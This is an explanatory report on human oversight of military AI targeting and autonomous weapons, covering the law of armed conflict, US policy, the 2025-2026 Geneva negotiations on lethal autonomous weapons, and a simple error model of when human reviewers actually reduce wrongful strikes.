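# Human oversight of military AI: whether it works, and what international agreements assume about it

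## What is human oversight of military AI supposed to do?

Human oversight of military AI means the arrangements by which people approve, supervise, limit or stop the use of force when software has helped choose a target or can attack one by itself. Armed forces already use software to sift surveillance footage, propose targets, match weapons to them and, in some air-defence systems, fire without waiting for an order. Most international texts on the subject treat a responsible person somewhere in this process as the main safeguard. Governments, lawyers and soldiers expect several different things of that person, and these expectations sometimes conflict.

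### From sensor to strike

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a truck that might be a missile launcher. Analysts locate the truck and keep it in view. Staff check it against intelligence records, estimate who else is nearby and pick a weapon. A commander with the necessary authority approves or refuses the attack. If the commander approves, a crew carries out the attack and analysts study the damage. US doctrine calls this sequence "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess" and uses it for unplanned targets. Planned targets, which staff may study for months, go through a slower six-step cycle that starts from the commander's objectives.

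Other armed forces divide the work differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. The phases overlap and repeat, and a decision to use force can originate in any of the first three.

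Militaries can use AI in every phase of targeting, but they use it more in some phases than in others. Blanchard and Bruun judged in mid-2025 that using it to set campaign goals was still more an aspiration than a practice. In target identification, software can flag a person as a suspected fighter because data on their daily habits resemble data on known suspects. During the execution phase, it can track people. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a given place. Software can also help staff map critical infrastructure before an attack, which may reduce civilian harm, and assess the damage afterwards.

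These tools can form a chain. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli describes three that the US military tested at a 2020 demonstration. A ground station called TITAN combined data from many sensors, a program called Prometheus recognised threats in the data and produced coordinates, and a third, FIRESTORM, paired each target with a weapon. None of the three is a weapon, but by the time a commander looks at the result, software has already identified the object, located it and matched it with a weapon. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, places most current use of AI decision support at this stage, before force is used. An early mistake can therefore look like an established fact to the person who approves the strike.

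### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but a person makes the formal decision. A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) does not need a person to decide on each attack. States negotiate over these weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

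An autonomous weapon does not have to contain AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, counts mines as autonomous weapons, along with some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to attack, and the rapid-fire guns that protect ships from missiles. Except for mines, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

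Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how their errors lead to deaths. An autonomous weapon that classifies a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if someone believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun argue that the two therefore need different safeguards. Safeguards for autonomous weapons tend to be limits that people set in advance on target types, area and duration, together with a means of stopping the weapon. Those for decision support depend on whether the user can challenge, correct or disregard the software's proposals.

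One machine can belong to both categories at different times. The crew of a US Patriot air-defence system can fire the same missile in a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, or switch to an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats usually describe the human role by where the person is relative to a "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack.

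With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot use force until a person approves the specific action. In an example from the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a loitering munition identifies and tracks a suspected hostile vessel, and an operator on a US destroyer in the Red Sea must authorise the attack.

With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a ship's close-in gun can open fire on an incoming missile, supervised by an operator who can cancel the attack.

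With a *human out of the loop*, the system selects and attacks targets with no human input or supervision after activation. For example, after a soldier lays an anti-vehicle mine and leaves, any vehicle heavy enough will set it off.

DiNapoli argues that the US military should stop using the terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop," partly because the label depends on which process the speaker has in mind. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance. His more serious objection is that the terms set no standard for what the person contributes. Someone who studies a target for an hour is in the loop, and so is someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on. He gives the example of C-RAM, a US Army system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies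 the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the task as nearing the limits of human reaction. Some critics would class such systems as out of the loop altogether. The three terms are still convenient for describing how a system works, as long as nobody treats them as a measure of safety.

### Why the law addresses people

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three main duties on anyone conducting an attack. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. *Precautions* are practical steps to protect civilians, including choosing less harmful means and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International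 Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) stress one precaution, the duty in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to do "everything feasible to verify" that a target is not civilian.

That article binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people. The ICRC gives two reasons for reading the other duties the same way. First, states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can comply with the law only through human decisions. Second, the judgements depend on context. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout, but its legal status changes twice. Proportionality is even harder to automate, because it weighs expected civilian deaths against military advantage, and the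 two have no common unit.

Blanchard and Bruun report broad recognition that people may rely on automated tools when making these judgements, but only within limits, and that legal responsibility cannot pass to a machine. States disagree about where the limits lie. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC holds that because nobody will assess the individual strike, the user must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints. The United States prefers a flexible standard of "appropriate" human judgement. Under that standard, a defensive counter-drone system may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city, because commanders have already exercised much of their judgement in testing, planning and setting the rules of engagement.

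### Five jobs for one reviewer

In a 2023 article that DiNapoli discusses, the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price listed nine roles that people play in automated decisions. Not all of them concern safety (one is to preserve human employment). In the debate over military AI, human overseers are expected to do five jobs.

The most familiar purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. If the software mistakes a school for a barracks, or relies on a record that is years out of date, the reviewer is supposed to notice and reject the recommendation. People usually have this purpose in mind when they call a system safe because a human checks it.

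The reviewer must also make legal judgements, even when the software has made no mistake. If a system correctly locates an enemy commander at home, someone still has to decide whether an attack would cause excessive harm to the commander's family and neighbours.

A third expectation is moral restraint. The law permits many attacks that a decent person might decline to carry out, such as killing an enemy soldier who plainly poses no threat at that moment. Some critics of autonomous weapons go further and question whether a machine ought to make life-and-death decisions at all. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom DiNapoli quotes, considers this the critical question. Anyone who thinks machines should not make these decisions has a reason to want a human to decide, even where that makes the outcome no more accurate.

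Human oversight is also meant to ensure that someone bears responsibility, so that investigators can establish what happened and courts or commanders can impose consequences. AI makes this harder, Blanchard and Bruun note, because nobody can fully explain the outputs of some software, and because many people, from designers to operators, make choices that contribute to a single result.

Finally, people are supposed to slow escalation. A pause before responding to an apparent attack gives commanders time to discover that the warning was false or to choose a smaller response. Woodcock and Dorsey defend this kind of friction in targeting generally, because it gives people room to verify, doubt and make legal assessments. The stakes are highest with nuclear weapons. In 2024 the White House barred US agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's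 decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

Human oversight can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at another. This happens most easily with responsibility and error-catching, and the clearest example in DiNapoli's article involves no AI. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's first investigation blamed the crew, and the Navy later brought charges against the captain. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying that system is known to have faced consequences. The crew were held accountable, but they had not been able to prevent the collision. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part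 of a car that absorbs the impact.

Sound legal reasoning can also fail to protect civilians if it relies on outdated information. On 28 February 2026 a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people. Woodcock and Dorsey cite press reports that analysts had known for years that parts of the target database relevant to Minab were out of date. A commander or lawyer could reason correctly from an outdated entry and still approve an attack on a school.

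Some of the jobs also conflict with each other. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting the system fire under rules people set beforehand. That is a good argument for moving human judgement earlier in air defence, where the target is usually a machine and delay can be deadly. The argument is much weaker for a planned strike on a house, where waiting may do little harm and a mistake cannot be undone.

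### Nominal review and effective oversight

In nominal review, a person formally approves a decision but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change it. Effective oversight is review or control that measurably reduces wrongful or mistaken uses of force. It doesn't have to happen at the moment of attack. For example, a limit on where a weapon may operate counts as oversight if it prevents wrongful or mistaken strikes.

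Decision-support systems are especially prone to nominal review, because the approval step can remain in the procedure even if reviewers stop checking recommendations carefully. Speed contributes to this, as does automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Blanchard and Bruun warn that under both pressures an operator may end up passively approving recommendations, so that the software works in practice as an autonomous weapon. The volume of targets can add to the problem. Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, which is about one every 50 seconds around the clock. Humans validate the targets before anyone fires, but how closely they can look depends on how many people share the work and how many identifications lead to a proposed strike.

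A formal procedure does not show which kind of review is taking place. For example, two accounts of Israel's practice differ on the role of AI, but a person could have signed off on every strike under either. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE defends the practice by arguing that Israel's forces use AI only for early intelligence-gathering, and that people later corroborate the findings and legal advisers review the attack. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine reports of the same forces' practice and argue that such systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, which can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

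DiNapoli's own test is that control is generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. This would exclude an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. But a reviewer may have this ability and seldom use it. Judging whether oversight is effective also requires knowing how many wrong recommendations reviewers reject, how many correct ones they reject, and whether review reduces wrongful strikes.

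## Which international agreements rely on human control, and what do they assume?

No treaty in force expressly requires a person to control an autonomous weapon or to check what a decision-support system recommends. Governments have instead put that expectation into a Pentagon directive, political declarations, leaders' summit statements and, since September 2026, a list of possible treaty elements adopted in Geneva by the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). International humanitarian law (IHL) still applies to these systems. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not specify how closely anyone must examine a system's recommendation.

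### "Appropriate" judgement and "meaningful" control

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. Its central requirement is that a weapon's commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The department revised the directive in January 2023, and the Lieber Institute still treated that version as current in May 2026.

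In Geneva, the United States still defends the flexible standard of "appropriate" judgement, which does not require manual control. A commander can satisfy the directive by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and then let the weapon select the individual targets.

The directive is much firmer about what happens before a weapon reaches the field. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must find its interface easy to understand. The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, but three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in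 cases of "urgent military need".

The directive also treats semi-autonomous weapons as a separate class, a distinction that reappeared in Geneva fourteen years later. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected, and such weapons generally escape the senior review. The physicist Mark Gubrud objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015 that a machine could identify and attack targets largely by itself and still count as semi-autonomous.

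In 2013 Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, called for a stricter standard: "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase shifted the debate from how autonomous a weapon may be to what a person must contribute. It probably caught on partly because governments could support it without agreeing on what "meaningful" required. By March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute, more than 70 states backed a binding standard of either meaningful human control or a diplomatic variant, "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

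Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a valley for an hour and attack any tank it finds. Under the US standard, the commander's judgement about the search area, its duration and the likely presence of civilians may be enough. Article 36's original wording refers to each attack, so a general judgement about the valley would be hard to defend unless tight limits made every possible strike foreseeable.

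The United States has consistently opposed a fixed threshold. It argues that IHL already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that a rigid rule would handicap its forces against enemies who accept no such limits. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. IHL does require those judgements, but it does not specify what a person must know, or how long they need, to make them properly. Supporters of a new standard want it to specify both.

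The choice of words has already affected the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. According to the Lieber Institute, in a 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon resisted contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use". Its later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control, which in practice means the directive's flexible standard.

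### What leaders and summits have promised

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed. It covers all military AI, including decision support, and places its use "within a responsible human chain of command and control". It is also unusually specific about training for the people who approve a system's use. They should be trained well enough to understand what the system can and cannot do, make "context-informed judgments" and "mitigate the risk of automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's recommendations too much. Each government decides how much training is enough.

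The first version of the declaration, from February 2023, also included a clause under which states would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The version states endorsed that November omitted the clause. A year later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower than the omitted clause because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president who personally ordered a launch after a false warning from an AI system would have complied with it.

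In February 2026 Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña. Thirty-five of the 85 states attending endorsed the summit's text, which affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourages clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States and China did not endorse it.

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026, but public accounts of what they agreed differ. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement into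 a written statement after the talks.

None of these promises is legally binding between states. The Pentagon's directive does bind the department's own staff, but the department can revise it.

Europe has binding rules on human oversight of AI, but they exempt defence. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so these duties do not cover someone checking an airstrike proposed by a military system. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also obliges its parties to have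 adequate oversight requirements, and it too excludes national defence.

### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS has made the most detailed attempt to describe what human control of a weapon involves. Its draft of 18 December 2025 describes a LAWS, affirms that IHL applies to it, and prohibits some uses. For example, states may not use a LAWS that is inherently indiscriminate, or one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. For LAWS that are not prohibited, the draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure" compliance with international law, and lists five measures by which states "should" provide it.

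The first is a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations. The second is a set of limits on the types of target, the weapon's running time and area of operation, and the number of attacks it may make by itself. The third is that the weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission. States should also ensure that someone can switch the weapon off in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself. They should confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

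Only the first of these measures depends mainly on a person's judgement. The others restrict the machine, and most can protect civilians even if nobody is watching when the weapon fires. A ten-kilometre limit, for example, does not depend on the operator being alert. No measure requires a person to review each target, which is unsurprising because a LAWS can by definition attack without such a review. "Human control" in this text therefore means something different from an officer approving a recommendation on a screen.

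Under a later part of the draft, states should test the weapons, including in realistic simulations, and train commanders and operators in the weapons' limits. They should also provide understandable interfaces and take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

That clause names no particular measure and does not fit the draft's subject well. With an autonomous weapon, automation bias would mostly affect a commander who trusts the weapon too readily before launch, or a supervisor on the loop who sees a bad attack coming and fails to stop it. The more familiar danger is that a reviewer accepts one wrong recommendation after another, but this arises with decision-support systems, which the draft does not cover.

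Campaigners had another reason for thinking this part of the text too weak. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, the Stop Killer Robots coalition asked states to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the opening of this part. The phrase implies that testing, training and the measures against bias go beyond what the law requires. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records complaints from other participants that previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared.

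### What governments cut

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the second day, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, but they weakened it in two rounds.

On the morning of 3 September, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised text without the paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that they could not use lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, he removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, and "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Germany, Austria, Chile and others regretted the loss but did not block the text.

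The changes to the paragraphs on human control were smaller but caused more alarm. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's debate, Sri Lanka objected to the new words "as feasible" in the paragraph on the factors people should consider when exercising judgement. It said the qualifier "transforms an imperative legal duty into a discretionary operational preference". IHL itself requires "feasible" precautions, but Sri Lanka was concerned that in intense operations a commander could call any real monitoring unfeasible. Stop Killer Robots feared that states would read the listed measures as options to choose from. A delegate from Nottingham University pointed out that the draft no longer had the word "human" before "control". Stop Killer Robots was less worried about that change, because the draft still recognised that human beings exercise the control.

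A second round of cuts followed before the group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September. The official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcript records Austria's complaint, at a preparatory meeting the following week, that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

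The table compares the December draft with the outcome, as the chair, delegations and Human Rights Watch described it.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", which people exercise "directly or indirectly" |
| Law that use must respect | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only |
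| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Cut |
| Design and development | States must apply the rules at both stages | References cut |
| Making, stockpiling and transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Removed on 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | Added in 2026, then cut |
| Legal review after significant modifications | States should carry it out | Missing or incomplete, according to France |
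| Changes that the weapon makes to its own mission parameters | Not without human intervention, if significant | Missing or incomplete, according to France |
| Automation bias | Prevent and mitigate "as much as possible" | Still in the draft of 3 September; not among the reported cuts |

The automation-bias clause is probably still in the final text. On 3 September Peru named it among the provisions it wanted to keep. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions, and France did not mention it when it told the preparatory meeting what was missing. The chair told the same meeting that the report contained a broad range of measures to reduce risk. But none of these accounts confirms that the clause was kept or that its wording stayed the same.

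Delegations also disagreed about how much practical content remained in the report. Italy said it had measures that made human judgement and control concrete, and the United States praised the paragraphs explaining how the two ideas relate. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply them in practice. Panama's complaint bears more on whether oversight will reduce wrongful strikes than the missing reference to ethics does, because a requirement for human judgement helps a commander little without some indication of the information, time and authority that the judgement needs.

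### Reservations and a two-year mandate

Turkey stated its reservations a few hours before adoption, according to a United Nations transcript. It said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations. Turkey reads "must" in the text as restating duties a state already has, and it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to verify targets. It added that the references to control and judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. In Turkey's view, a weapon may also act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand.

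Russia welcomed the report at the preparatory meeting but maintained that new restrictions are unnecessary. It said that human control is important for ensuring compliance with IHL, but that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages under IHL because they can reduce the harmful effects of attacks, a claim the United States also makes.

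Turkey's reading gives the new text little legal effect of its own, and Russia's would let each government judge its own compliance. Both readings are compatible with the report, which has no binding force. A contributor to Articles of War, the Lieber Institute's publication, concluded that the report does little more than reiterate existing IHL. That may be too dismissive, because the states in the CCW had no agreed description of an autonomous weapon before September 2026, and the United States, which had rejected the words "human control" in March, afterwards praised the group for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment".

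Support for binding rules had meanwhile grown. In September 2025 Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) represented 39 parties to the convention, and three observers associated themselves with it. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 parties, but a majority in the CCW cannot overrule the rest. India wanted more time for structured deliberation and warned against impeding legitimate research. The United States proposed a mandate of several years with technical subgroups, and China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

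The Review Conference reached a compromise early on 21 November 2026, giving the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. That could be a binding protocol, like the convention's existing ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, Anews reports, and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before in a UN General Assembly committee.

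### Two forms of the same assumption

In these texts, governments rely on human control in two ways. They require it, presuming that it will lead to lawful use. They also use it to limit the scope of the rules on autonomous weapons, so that the rules do not apply if a person has chosen or approved the target.

The key sentence of the December draft is an example of the first use. It describes human judgement and control as "needed" to ensure compliance, which makes them a necessary condition but does not guarantee that a weapon under human control will comply. This matters little if a state takes the accompanying measures seriously, because limits on area, duration and targets can prevent some mistakes that a supervisor would miss. It matters much more if a state keeps the general principle but chooses the form of control itself, as Russia proposes, because nominal review could then satisfy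 the requirement.

The Political Declaration warns of automation bias, the Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing, and the December draft combines training with hard limits on the weapon. But none of the three sets a performance standard for the people involved, such as the share of wrong recommendations a reviewer should be able to catch. A state can follow all the advice on training and still not know whether its reviewers stop mistaken attacks.

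US policy drew this boundary earlier, calling a weapon "semi-autonomous" if a human selects its target. In Geneva, the boundary came up in the debate over how to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). The draft excluded a system when the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel defended this exclusion on 1 September by arguing that once those personnel have determined the target, a human has already made the critical judgement, and the moment of the attack is secondary.

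Other delegations thought that choosing the target was not enough. Following a point from Brazil, Norway wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also settled the circumstances of the attack. This matters because a target, like the bus in the ICRC's example, can return to civilian use before the weapon arrives. Singapore replied that nobody can determine those circumstances in advance, since weather changes and enemies move, and suggested that personnel should take the "anticipated" circumstances into account. China objected that a test based on the moment of engagement would cover many weapons that are not autonomous, including passively triggered ones that armies have used since the First World War. Belgium, by contrast, feared that any such addition would let autonomous weapons escape the description as soon as a person had fixed the target and the timing in advance.

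Three days later the chair read out the group's understanding of the final wording. The description depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. A "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they specify only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system is still a LAWS.

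This means a manufacturer cannot avoid the rules by calling a weapon a tool for assisting operators if it can find and attack targets alone. Such a weapon would also still fit the description if it were ordered to destroy any radar of a certain type within a certain area. The position of a weapon with two modes, such as the Patriot, is less clear. Its auto-fire mode brings it within the description, but the exclusion for specific targets seems to apply when the crew decides on each target. The chair said only that the two sentences of the provision belong together.

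Decision-support systems fall almost entirely outside the definition of LAWS. Suppose software produces a list of suspected fighters, an officer approves each name after a few seconds, and a pilot drops the bombs. This arrangement is not a LAWS, however little the officer knows about the names, because no part of it can attack without a person. The chair's phrase "have themselves determined" could support the argument that the officer determined nothing and merely accepted the software's choice, but that argument applies only if the system can also carry out the attack by itself. The chair also recorded no minimum time or information for the decision.

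The officer still has duties under IHL, including the duty to verify the target if the state is bound by that duty. The Political Declaration's advice on training and automation bias also applies to the officer's work if the state has endorsed the Declaration. The elements that governments will spend the next two years developing into an instrument do not cover the officer's work.

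## What must be true for a human reviewer to make a system safer?

An officer who approves each name on a list after a few seconds satisfies any rule that requires only a human decision, but making the system safer takes more than that. Most research on what else is needed concerns hospitals, courts and hiring, but much of it also applies to targeting.

### Five conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. A person can do that reliably only if some available action would avert the harm, and if they know about the danger, are able to carry out the action, and want to. Someone reviewing targets therefore needs independent information, an understanding of the system's limits, enough time, authority to refuse, and willingness to use that authority.

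Suppose software recommends attacking a warehouse because it once held missiles, but an aid agency has since filled it with food. The reviewer needs evidence that could reveal the change, such as a recent photograph or a report from someone nearby. Without it, even a careful reviewer will approve the attack. Bode (2026), a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, told a meeting in Geneva in June that people using military AI should be able to cross-check its outputs with other data and intelligence.

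A finished target profile can also hide information the military has. The international lawyer Rosa Villar points out in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that the software has already filtered the data and chosen which features matter, so the officer sees a conclusion and little of its context. She has fewer objections to software that only gathers and displays information and leaves people to work out what is a lawful target.

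A recent photograph helps only if the reviewer thinks to look at it. Nobody can investigate hundreds of recommendations from scratch, so reviewers have to know where the software tends to fail. For example, it might identify tanks reliably but do poorly on buildings that have changed use. Sterz and colleagues require only that reviewers know enough for the job. Even software that explains its outputs may not give them that knowledge. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that explanations do not guarantee that people understand a system or intervene reliably.

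The time a reviewer needs depends on what they are checking. Someone who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker can hit the stop button by reflex, and Sterz and colleagues count that as a real decision. Finding out what is inside a warehouse takes longer, because someone has to request a photograph, wait for it and study it. Knowing what to ask for doesn't help the reviewer if the attack goes ahead first.

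The reviewer's refusal must also have an effect. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that change nothing, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's decisions by default. An officer has only a pseudo-option if every target they refuse goes to a more compliant colleague. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends designing systems so that staff can reject an output without disrupting the rest of the workflow, and so that ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level of review.

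A reviewer with the power to refuse may still not want to use it. Reviewers who must file a report each time they overrule the software may let a doubtful output through if they can't easily explain their doubt. Conflicting duties can have a similar effect, as when one officer must both produce targets quickly and vet them. Sterz and colleagues add that a reviewer must be alert enough to follow through on a decision, which an exhausted one may not be.

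### A simple model of errors

Let *e* be the error rate, the share of recommendations that are wrong. A recommendation is wrong if the attack should not go ahead, whether because the software has misidentified the target or because the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false-rejection rate, *f*, is the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects. Then:

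share of approved targets that are wrong = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The fraction divides the number of wrong recommendations that get through by the total number that get through. Before review, the ratio of wrong recommendations to correct ones is e to 1 − e. Review multiplies that ratio by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is less than one only if d is greater than f. So review makes the approved list more accurate than the original only if the reviewer rejects wrong recommendations at a higher rate than correct ones.

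The figures in this table are illustrative and do not describe any real system. In each row the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | d | f | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Rejects at random | 30% | 30% | 70 | 700 | 10% |
| Doubts the wrong cases | 30% | 40% | 70 | 610 | 11.5% |
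| Weak | 30% | 5% | 70 | 925 | 7.6% |
| Strong | 90% | 5% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |

The reviewer who rejects at random prevents 30 wrong attacks only because there are 300 fewer attacks, and cancelling 300 attacks by lottery would have the same effect.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, from psychology, to people checking AI. The theory makes a similar distinction between a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell errors from sound outputs, and their response bias, which is how readily they report an error. Ordering reviewers to be more suspicious mostly changes their bias, so it tends to raise d and f together. Better information can raise d without raising f.

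Reviewers' authority and willingness to reject errors also affect the result, because an error they notice but don't reject still goes through. A reviewer who notices 90 of the 100 errors but dares to reject only a third of those stops 30, the same number as someone who notices only 30 and rejects them all.

False rejections can also do harm. The strong reviewer in the table rejects 45 valid targets, and some of those may be launchers that are later used to kill people. The trade-off gets worse as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to catch. If only 10 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same reviewer would catch nine of them and reject about 50 correct ones. False rejections are easier to accept for a planned strike than in missile defence.

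*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses signal detection to model a person and an automated weapon that both classify targets. The best threshold for calling something a target in this model depends on how common real targets are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Consistent with this, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that, for advice in general, leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

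### What careful review costs

At 20 minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, they take less than six hours, so one person could finish them in a day. Hill and Gerras (2026), professors at the US Army War College, quote a user of Israel's Lavender system who reported spending 20 seconds on each target.

Suppose the slow reviews achieve the 90% detection rate in the table and the quick ones only 30%. The slow reviews would then prevent 60 more wrong attacks and take about 328 more hours, or roughly five and a half hours for each additional wrong attack prevented. For planned strikes, that looks like a small amount of extra time.

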